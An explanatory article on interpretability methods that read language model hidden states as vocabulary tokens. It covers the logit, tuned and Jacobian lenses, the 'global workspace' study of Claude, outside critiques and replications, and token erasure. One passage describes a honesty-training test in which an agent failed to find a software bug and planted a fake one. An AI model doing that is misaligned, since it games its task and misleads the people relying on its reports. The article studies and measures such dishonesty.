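# Does translating a language model's internal states into words lose information?

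## What it means to turn a model's internal state into words

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Between input and output, it works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't understand just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these programs, have therefore developed several ways to translate the vectors into words. Many of these methods use only words, or bits of words, from the model's fixed vocabulary. The translations reduce thousands of numbers to a handful of words, which raises the question of what the words leave out and whether it matters.

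In this debate, "tokenisation" means assigning vocabulary items to internal states. The term more often refers to how software splits the input text before the model processes it. The account below starts with that step, but the dispute is not about it.

### From a prompt to an answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of the company's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". This prompt is a useful example because the most important word, "spider", isn't in it.

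Software first cuts the sentence into tokens. A token is one item from the fixed list that the model can read and write: often a word, sometimes a fragment, a digit or a punctuation mark. The whole list is the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which a good deal of this research began, has 50,257 items in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the entry in the list and its occurrence in a text are different things. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, call the entry a "vocabulary item" and the occurrence a "token", but use "token" for both where the meaning is clear.)

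The model then turns each token in the prompt into a vector by looking up the token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every vocabulary item. In the largest GPT-2, each row has 1,600 numbers.

Now the layers go to work, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another, which is how anything about spinning webs can reach the position of the word "is". The other part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it finds there. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that after layer ℓ the vector at position t is

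h_ℓ(t) = e(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t) + … + u_ℓ(t)

where e(t) is the token's embedding and u_i(t) is whatever layer i added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers pass their results through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation.

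The model multiplies the hidden state from its last layer by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every vocabulary item. This gives one score, or logit, per item, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the spider prompt, the most probable token is "8".

The unembedding scores which tokens the model may output next, so despite its name, it does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has no layers, in which a token's vector goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is predict which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any method that uses the unembedding to read vectors from the middle of a model is therefore biased towards the model's output.

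If each of the eleven words in the prompt is one token, the largest GPT-2 would compute 528 hidden states, or about 845,000 numbers, before producing its first token. Gurnee and colleagues searched the corresponding states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for "spider" using the Jacobian lens, a method that ranks vocabulary items by how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to say them, now or later. They found "spider" in the intermediate layers. When they replaced the "spider" part of each state with an "ant" part and left the rest alone, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

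A hidden state can also hold a lot of information that has no bearing on the next token. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses to the Anthropic study. His prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the position of "Jordan", early layers combine "the current token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael", and the combination works like a database key that retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts about him. None of these is likely to be the next word, and the word "sport" has not yet appeared. Later positions retrieve whichever fact is needed.

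### Sampling, reading and describing

Three different operations turn vectors like these into words, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A model ordinarily produces text by sampling. It draws one token from the final probabilities, adds it to the text, and continues from there. The text then contains "8" but doesn't show how close the runner-up was in probability. The hidden states behind that token aren't lost immediately, though, because attention at later positions can still read from earlier ones. If sampling does lose something important, the loss affects the model itself, which has to continue without that information.

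To produce a word readout, a researcher takes a hidden state from the middle of the model's computation and converts it into a ranked list of vocabulary items. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, so any information the list omits is lost only to the reader.

The remaining operation uses a second model to describe the hidden state in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Sentences can relate concepts to each other, which a list cannot do, but they can also make fluent, false claims about the input.

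On the spider prompt, the sampled token is "8" and a readout from the middle layers contains "spider". A written description might mention a question about an arachnid's legs. All three put the same run into words, but a finding about what one omits does not carry over to the others.

### The logit lens

The simplest word readout needs no new machinery. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took vectors from the middle of GPT-2, skipped all the remaining layers and applied the unembedding straight away:

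lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The post named this method the logit lens. Much of the output was readable, which wasn't obvious in advance because the unembedding normally receives only vectors from the final layer.

The test text was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, with the top guess printed for every position at every other layer. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Slightly later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and by the middle of the network the model's final choice often ranked near the top. Some of the intermediate guesses were wrong but plausible. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" (the real text has "billion", and GPT-2's final top guess was a comma). After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor" at first and "oregressive" in later layers.

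nostalgebraist offers two reasons why the logit lens works. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from the first layer to the last. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. One can imagine a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer begins by rotating the vectors in some arbitrary way. The lens would then print gibberish even though all the information survived, so how readable a state is doesn't show how much information it holds.

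The post also describes a case where the lens was slow to show the model's prediction. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readout at that position until the very last layers. In a follow-up check of the *input* tokens, many ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a list of 50,257 but too low to be seen by anyone who reads only the top ten. nostalgebraist guessed that these traces of the input are related to how the model keeps rare words available for copying, but admitted that other rare tokens in the tests did not fit this explanation.

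The post that introduced the logit lens calls it a "lens" because it is only one way of extracting information from the vectors, and says it gives "some of what is going on, not all of it". It adds that the vectors probably also contain information that no one could understand by looking at scores over tokens. The Jacobian lens adds a correction for changes of coordinates between layers and is otherwise the same as the logit lens. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the logit lens becomes hard to read.

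### What "losing information" can mean

The strictest charge against a word readout is that nobody could rebuild the hidden state from it. Whether that is true depends on how much of the readout one keeps. Dar and colleagues set out the algebra. Let x be a hidden state with d numbers, and let E be the matrix that turns it into e scores, xE. If e is at least as large as d, and E has full rank (roughly, none of its rows is redundant), then there is a second matrix E′ for which EE′ is the identity. Multiplying the scores by E′ gives x back:

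(xE)E′ = x(EE′) = x

In the largest GPT-2, 1,600 numbers become 50,257 scores. The translation is longer than the original, and on paper it loses nothing. (The derivation ignores the normalisation step, on the ground that it alters a vector's magnitude and not its direction.)

Elhage and colleagues found that in models with long vectors, the embedding and unembedding vectors are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. Some parts of a hidden state therefore barely affect the scores, and recovering them would take very precise arithmetic. A full list of fifty thousand scores is also impractical for a person to read, so Dar and colleagues keep only the k highest. A short list such as the top ten no longer guarantees that the hidden state can be recovered, because many different vectors share the same list.

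Even someone who doesn't care about any of this might object that the readout omits something the model later uses. Settling that requires an experiment rather than algebra. A researcher has to change some content of the state and check whether the output changes, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant".

Or the scores may contain something meaningful that the human reader never learns. A concept may have no single token. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears in the Jacobian lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together. Gurnee and colleagues add that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related.

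An experiment on line breaks in the same study separates these complaints fairly well. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages set in lines of limited width and had it continue them. The model needs some running count of characters to break lines in the right place, and its continuations did break at about the right column. Yet in the researchers' most detailed example, no two-digit number appeared among the top three words of the readout anywhere in the prompt. They also used the directions that the lens associates with number tokens to shift every count in the forties to the matching value in the sixties, but the line break didn't move.

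Two other prompts kept the passage but changed the question. One asked for the count. Numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions, the model answered "46", and the same shift changed its answer to "65". The other asked only for the first letter of the count. Numbers appeared at even more positions, though the model never had to output one, and the shift changed its answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages.

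The readout lost the character count in the sense that it omitted something the model used, at least during ordinary line-breaking. The model relied on a count, and the list had no number in it. But the count could probably still be reconstructed from the complete set of scores. It must be somewhere in the hidden states, and Gurnee and colleagues report that in the middle layers the vectors behind their lens span most of the residual stream. The scores should therefore carry some trace of the count, but it would be spread over tokens that have nothing to do with numbers, and a person looking at the top three words would never find it.

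The spider prompt gives the opposite result. A list of ten words was not enough to reconstruct any of those hidden states, but it included the ordinary English word for the component that determined whether the answer was 8 or 6.

### Four views

The literature contains four views of how much these translations miss, and they are not mutually exclusive. The Anthropic study by Gurnee and colleagues supplies evidence for two of them. It argues that the unspoken concepts a model reasons with already take a word-like form, as directions tied to tokens the model could output. The second view is more cautious about how much this word-like form captures. In the study's own measurements, at least nine-tenths of the variation in hidden states lies outside the word-linked part, and Nanda, writing in Dehaene and colleagues, calls a one-to-one match between concepts and tokens "highly unlikely". *We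 Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for some of the machines' concepts because humans and machines divide up the world differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use whole sentences in existing words, which can express what a weighted list of items from a fixed vocabulary cannot.

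## The view that models already work in word-like units

A word readout would lose little if the model already worked in a format close to words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude does this for the intermediate results it computes when it works something out in steps. They say it keeps these results in a shared format that many parts of the network can read, made up of directions tied to single vocabulary items. They don't claim this for grammar, line lengths or most of the other information in a hidden state. Nearly all their evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, so their argument depends on how accurate the lens is.

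### How the Jacobian lens works

Where the logit lens skips the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens (J-lens for short) first estimates what they would do to the hidden state.

Take the hidden state h_ℓ(t), at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ. The change passes through the later layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it shifts the final-layer state h_L(t′) at position t and at every position after it. If δ is small enough, the shift is close to a matrix times δ:

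shift in h_L(t′) ≈ [∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)] · δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes as one number in the earlier state changes.

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the particular use this prompt makes of it. Strengthening "spider" in a question about legs should make "8" more likely, while in a sentence about phobias it would do something else. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general part. They therefore average over every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to a model's training data:

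J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) over prompts, over t, and over t′ ≥ t

This leaves one matrix per layer, which they compute once and reuse. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) The rest is the model's ordinary output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case of this formula in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Using it amounts to assuming that the remaining layers make no difference.

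A toy model shows what the correction does. Suppose its hidden states have two numbers and its vocabulary has two words. The score for "cat" is the first number, the score for "dog" is the second, and the later layers always swap the two. A middle-layer state of (0, 3) will become (3, 0), so the model will predict "cat". The logit lens scores (0, 3) directly and returns "dog". The J-lens first applies the averaged Jacobian, which here is the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and returns "cat". Real layers do different things on different prompts, so the average is only an approximation.

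In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the public version of his invited commentary, Neel Nanda adds a second reason why the J-lens does better than the logit lens, which is that it counts effects on later tokens. Most of the gain in the study's own measurements comes from this, and a version of the J-lens limited to the current position does only slightly better than the logit lens. That fits his Michael Jordan example, where "basketball" becomes a likely word only some way after "Jordan".

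### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, also applies a matrix to the hidden state before the unembedding, and adds a constant. At each layer, it learns the matrix and constant that best predict the model's final output, and this training is a problem for this purpose.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is "Mars". They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In the J-lens, "color" appears first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it prints fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens puts "red" at the top from layer 38 on. It ranks "Mars" lower, and only in some layers.

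In this context, a state that contains "Mars" is a good predictor of "red", so a map trained to predict the output learns to produce "red". Nanda explains that regression predicts which concepts the model will end up representing from those it represents now, and so picks up everything the later layers usually compute from a concept. The Jacobian instead measures what the model would become more likely to output if the concept were very slightly stronger. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the constant, which is the same for every input.

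Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known, unspoken intermediate word. The J-lens was best at finding that word on all six, though only modestly ahead of the logit lens on two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the poetry and word-association sets. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse at this than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't see this as a problem, since they built the J-lens to find intermediate steps.

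### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's J-lens vector. Moving the hidden state slightly in the direction of this vector raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. The inner product of a state with the "spider" vector measures how strongly the state leans towards "spider".

There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in a hidden state, so a weighted sum of enough of them could produce practically any state. Saying that a state "can be written in J-lens vectors" is therefore informative only if the sums are restricted. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at once, with weights of zero or more. The states that meet these conditions make up the J-space. It is not a vector space, because the sum of two of its members can require too many vectors.

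The usual limit is 25 vectors. The researchers chose it by rebuilding real hidden states from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25. Any hidden state then splits into its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder, which holds most of the variance.

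The view applies only to part of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens outputs mostly noise, and in the last few it outputs the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between, from about 38 to 92, the workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information among its specialised parts. They don't know whether the early layers contain nothing word-like or whether the lens fails there.

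### Swapping a step that the model never writes

A link between the J-lens and what the model says is partly built in, since the lens measures effects on output. It is less obvious that the same directions should carry steps the model never says. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the hidden state. For "spider" and "ant", with J-lens vectors v_s and v_a, they find the two coefficients c_s and c_a that describe the part of the state lying in the plane of those vectors. They then exchange the coefficients:

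h_new = h + (c_a − c_s) · v_s + (c_s − c_a) · v_a

If the state had 4 units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant", it now has half a unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". Everything outside the plane stays the same. The researchers make this swap at every token position and let the model continue. This swap changed the answer to the spider prompt from 8 to 6. The researchers didn't edit the number of legs; later layers took the animal from this direction and retrieved the number of legs.

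Another possibility is that the "ant" vector already contains a little of "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the team swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the concept swap were inserting the answer, both kinds should take effect at the same layers. But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

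Nanda raises a related alternative explanation for how a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might have a general direction for Frenchness, which gives "France" when combined with "is a country" and "Paris" when combined with "is a capital". It could then work out the Frenchness and the need for a capital in parallel and add them, without two-step reasoning. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at any given layer. They don't in Claude, and he thinks this explanation is unlikely.

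The larger test used 50 two-hop prompts like the spider one. For each prompt, the researchers swapped the hidden step for a random replacement from the same category, and counted a success when the model's top choice became the answer that fits the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

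Some individual cases are more striking than the averages. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In another case, the researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping these contents reversed the model's choice in both versions. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5's readout reached 21 first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

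### One vector for many questions

A word-like code would be of limited use if each circuit had its own version of "France". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts that ask different things. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists the model's answers for one set of prompts: Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and yuan for the currency. Anthropic reasons that if each type of question drew on its own version of "France", a single swap would have changed at most one answer.

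Swaps worked less reliably when Gurnee and colleagues tested them systematically. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question, for 192 trials in total. The model's top answer was the right one for the new concept in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Since the model has a whole vocabulary to choose from, 40% is far above chance, but most swaps at normal strength still failed.

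Swaps worked best when the hidden state already pointed strongly along the source word's vector, as it did for countries, and worst for number words, where it barely did. The authors suggest two possible reasons. Claude may handle small numbers somewhere outside the J-space, or its working direction for "three" may not be the J-lens vector for "three". Either would be a problem for the strongest form of the view, because even having an ordinary word for a concept in the vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee that the model uses the matching direction.

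The weights also provide some evidence. In the middle layers, the feed-forward network of the next layer responds about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. It shows no such boost for the directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to. But the researchers also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns its own dictionary of directions without reference to the vocabulary. In the early workspace layers, the dictionary entries that aligned best with the J-space got an even stronger response than the J-lens vectors did. The researchers conclude that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses, so on their evidence the working format is close to the vocabulary but doesn't match it exactly.

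### English in the middle of a Chinese answer

If concepts have a shared format, the prompt's language shouldn't matter much. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the Chinese answer, the English tokens "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". They then swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", using only the English vectors, and the output changed to 长 ("long").

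They interpret this as the model, in some sense, thinking in English and storing which language to translate into. Wendler and colleagues had earlier used the logit lens and also found English-aligned states in the middle of non-English texts.

Nanda finds the result interesting but worries that it may be partly spurious. He expects "big" and 大 to have similar vectors that differ mainly by a component for the language. English tokens are also more common, so their vectors may be slightly longer, which would make their scores vary more and put them at the top of a ranked list more often. The readout would then look English even if the underlying state belonged to neither language. If the vectors are that similar, swapping the English pair would also move the Chinese pair. Still, he thinks the study suggests that English is Claude's default, and he suspects that models from Chinese developers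 use a mixture.

He doubts the English part of the claim more than the shared part. If a vector raises the scores of both "big" and 大, and editing it through English words changes a Chinese answer, that is good evidence for one concept behind both words. It is harder to tell from a ranked list of tokens whether "big" is the concept's proper name or only the nearest label with a high score.

### Why a model would use words

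Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for a verbal workspace. The first is that a language model can act only by producing tokens. Whatever it computes must end up as words, so a format already aligned with the vocabulary saves translation later. The second is that its inputs are mostly words too. A brain has to convert sensory signals into muscle commands, a very different kind of signal, whereas a language model reads and writes the same kind of token. The simplest internal code may therefore be that of the tokens themselves.

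If the first explanation is right, language models that can also generate images could develop a visual part to their workspace. The paper does not test this prediction.

Nanda's third idea is that word-like directions solve a coordination problem. Many circuits need to use the same direction for "basketball", but it hardly matters which one. Each training example adjusts only some of these circuits and pushes them in somewhat arbitrary directions. If the pushes lean even slightly towards the direction that makes the model say "basketball", that lean adds up over many examples while the rest cancels out. The circuits settle on this output direction because it is the only one that is the same for all of them.

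A training experiment gives the view some support of a different kind. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change what it does, even when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues took ten thousand partly finished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Haiku 4.5 only on its answers to these questions. They then tested it without the questions. In one test, the model had to summarise progress on a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. A grading model scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared in the J-lens before the model had written anything. Nanda liked the experiment but didn't count it as much evidence for the J-lens account,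 because other theories of how these models work could also have suggested it.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, would give a broader reason for machine concepts to match human words. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't matter at a distance. To predict how hard a gas pushes on a piston, you need to know its pressure, not the position of each molecule. The hypothesis is that the world allows compact summaries of this sort, that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones, and that these are largely the concepts people already have. If so, a model would have a concept of a spider for much the same reason that people do.

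This explanation, unlike those above, suggests that a system trained on pictures may share the same concepts. It would have no particular reason to share them if they looked human only because a language model works with words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares J-lens vectors across language and vision models and finds that they agree approximately up to a rotation, with a similar result for video models. The coordinates differ, but the angles and distances between vectors are roughly the same. If "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "Paris" in one model, it tends to be so in another. The title refers to an earlier conjecture that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a common representation of the world.

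The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement, but it's weaker evidence than it may look, for two reasons. Many vision models learn from captions or labels that people wrote, so they can pick up human categories that way. And J-lens vectors belong to tokens, so the comparison covers only concepts that already have a name. Two models could agree closely on all of those and still have other concepts that nobody has named.

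### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are not public, but they can run the same method on open models. Anthropic released its code, and in *Welcome to the J-Space* (2026), Lin and Chanin announced J-lenses on the interpretability site Neuronpedia for twelve models, including Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider readout on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replace it. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The article doesn't try the swap on Gemma, so it confirms that the word is present in the model's internal states but not that the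 model uses it.

Nanda ran the most thorough independent test, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and tried many of the original experiments. The multilingual results held up, both for reading the intermediate concept and for swapping it, with the Chinese tokens as a baseline. The results on prompts with typing errors also held up. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed.

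On the two-hop prompts, which matter most here, swapping the intermediate concept had an effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, as one would expect from the Frenchness explanation. Nanda attributes this to the test set, because Qwen could manage only fairly easy questions, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He may well be right, but the central result for this view, that a model gets a hidden intermediate step from a word's direction and computes something new from it, is still much better established for Claude than for any of these open models. Nanda says that he replicated the core claims and is persuaded that the workspace exists, though he regards the J-lens as a rough way to access it.

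*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, is more negative. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, by what the author calls a rounding error. However, most of the test measured how well each lens predicts the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues had already reported the J-lens does badly. The post also shows why this measure misleads. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the averaged Jacobian, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, even though its top-ranked token across 60 prompts was always one of the same nine filler tokens.

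The J-lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens. This finding is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens is designed to take later tokens into account. The post reports no test for unspoken intermediate steps, so its findings don't directly contradict the Claude results. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich workspace. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of one.

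The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has also criticized the study. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he complains that it seems unlikely ever to go through peer review. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter post about the dispute, he also notes that Anthropic's own code, run on open models, shows no clear division into early, middle and late layers. Nanda's results on Qwen fall between the two accounts. He found similar blocks of layers, but their edges were blurrier and the middle block looked like two or three overlapping bands.

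Hoel also objects that the plain logit lens already captures much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues admit. This is a fair objection to how much credit the new method deserves, but it also suggests that less is lost in translating the model's states into words. The logit lens makes no correction for the remaining layers, so if it can find "Mars" in the middle of the network, the model must be storing "Mars" in a form very close to the one it would use to output it.

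Nanda's team also found that the J-lens sometimes shows Chinese phrases about meaning when Qwen reads English text, which the original study had not reported. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which are whole phrases. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the J-lens showed 什么意思 ("what meaning"), and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". Similar tokens appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from these tokens, Qwen got worse at recognising what kind of text it was reading. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally explained the pun, but after the push it praised the egg as a "nutritional powerhouse". The examples are hand-picked, and removing the tokens' directions outright had little effect, so Nanda calls the finding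 preliminary. He suspects that English-language models have the same kind of state, and that the lens misses it there because no single English token means "what does this mean".

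## The view that a vocabulary readout misses most of the state

People who think that word readouts miss most of a hidden state believe that its content usually has no matching token. In their view, the Jacobian lens can be right about "spider" even though "spider" is a small part of what the vector holds. Much of the evidence that it is a small part comes from the study that introduced the lens.

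### How much the word vectors rebuild

An algorithm approximates a hidden state from the workspace layers by picking the 25 or so J-lens vectors whose weighted sum comes closest to it. Gurnee and colleagues found that this sum never explains more than 10% of the variance beyond what a control set of random directions does.

The control matters because the algorithm selects the directions that best fit each state. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and 32,000 vocabulary items. Twenty-five random directions fixed in advance would capture about 0.6% of a state (25 divided by 4,096). But the best 25 out of 32,000 random directions would capture roughly 7% of any state, because some of them happen to point partly along it. The figure for Claude will differ, but there too only the excess over chance is evidence about words.

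The share can be small even though the J-lens vectors together span most or all of the space, as a toy case shows. Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These span the space, since a weighted sum of all three can produce any state. Now allow only one vector at a time, with a weight of zero or more. The state (0, 5, 0) can still be matched exactly. For (2, 2, 1), the best match is either (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0), which captures 4 of the state's 9 units of squared length, or 44%. Only states on the three rays along these vectors can be matched exactly, and those rays make up almost none of the space.

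The J-space has the same shape in more dimensions, but with cones instead of rays, one for each set of 25 J-lens vectors. It is limited because each state can use only a few vectors at once, not because of what the vectors span together. Allowing more vectors would rebuild more of each state, but no better than adding meaningless directions would, so a reader would learn nothing from the extra accuracy.

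Even when a concept has its own token, most of its representation lies outside the J-space. The researchers recorded Claude's state just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept, then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The remainder should be specific to that concept, but 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance. For an unspoken middle step, such as "China", in a two-hop question, 25 vectors accounted for about 10–15%.

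However, share of variance does not measure share of information, because a direction that varies widely can carry almost no content and one that varies little can carry the fact that decides the answer. One of the study's experiments suggests that the remainder is not mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues built a detector for the past tense from the difference between average states with and without it, then removed the detector's J-space part. The detector still responded to real past-tense sentences by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Detectors for programming language, part of speech and capitalisation also responded by at least three standard deviations.

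The figure of 25 also overstates how many separate ideas the readout holds. After Claude read just the word "shark", its readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers also gave Claude lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after the first few items, including words Claude had not reached yet. For a list of animals, a person looking at the readout could tell that the list was about animals but not which animals were on it. Claude may not have lost track of them, since attention can still go back to the earlier positions.

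Gurnee and colleagues say they can't interpret the top tokens at some positions. They don't know whether these tokens reflect noise, concepts that no single token names, or real content they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

### Concepts without a token of their own

Like "prompt injection", other long names appear in the J-lens only in pieces. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. A more abstract concept may be weakly associated with many tokens and strongly with none, and then nothing recognisable reaches the top of the list. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this explains some of their failed swaps.

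The tokens that make up a word often have nothing to do with its meaning. Llama 2 7B's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied how a model turns such fragments into a usable word. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the token at a hidden state's position, or at a nearby one, from that state alone. They reasoned that if the model stores "Star Wars" at its last token, the state at "Wars" might contain a trace of "Star".

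Feucht and colleagues report on their project page that, contrary to their expectations, the probes rapidly lost the ability to recover the preceding tokens, and even the current one, at the last token of a name. This happened within roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. In "Star Wars", it happened at "Wars" but not at "Star", and it didn't happen at ordinary tokens. Words made of several tokens, such as "intermittent", showed the same pattern. The researchers call it token erasure. They think the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole, and so has an implicit vocabulary of words, names and set phrases like "break a leg" in addition to its official one.

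They then used erasure to search for the items of this vocabulary. Let δ(t, i) be how far the probe's probability for the correct token, i places from position t, falls between layer 1 and layer 9. A sequence of n tokens ending at position q gets the score

score = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ±δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where the sum runs over every position t in the sequence and the two places before it (i = −1 and −2). The sign is plus if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies outside. A sequence therefore scores well when the model forgets its parts and nothing else. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, whose official vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many others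 were longer stretches such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

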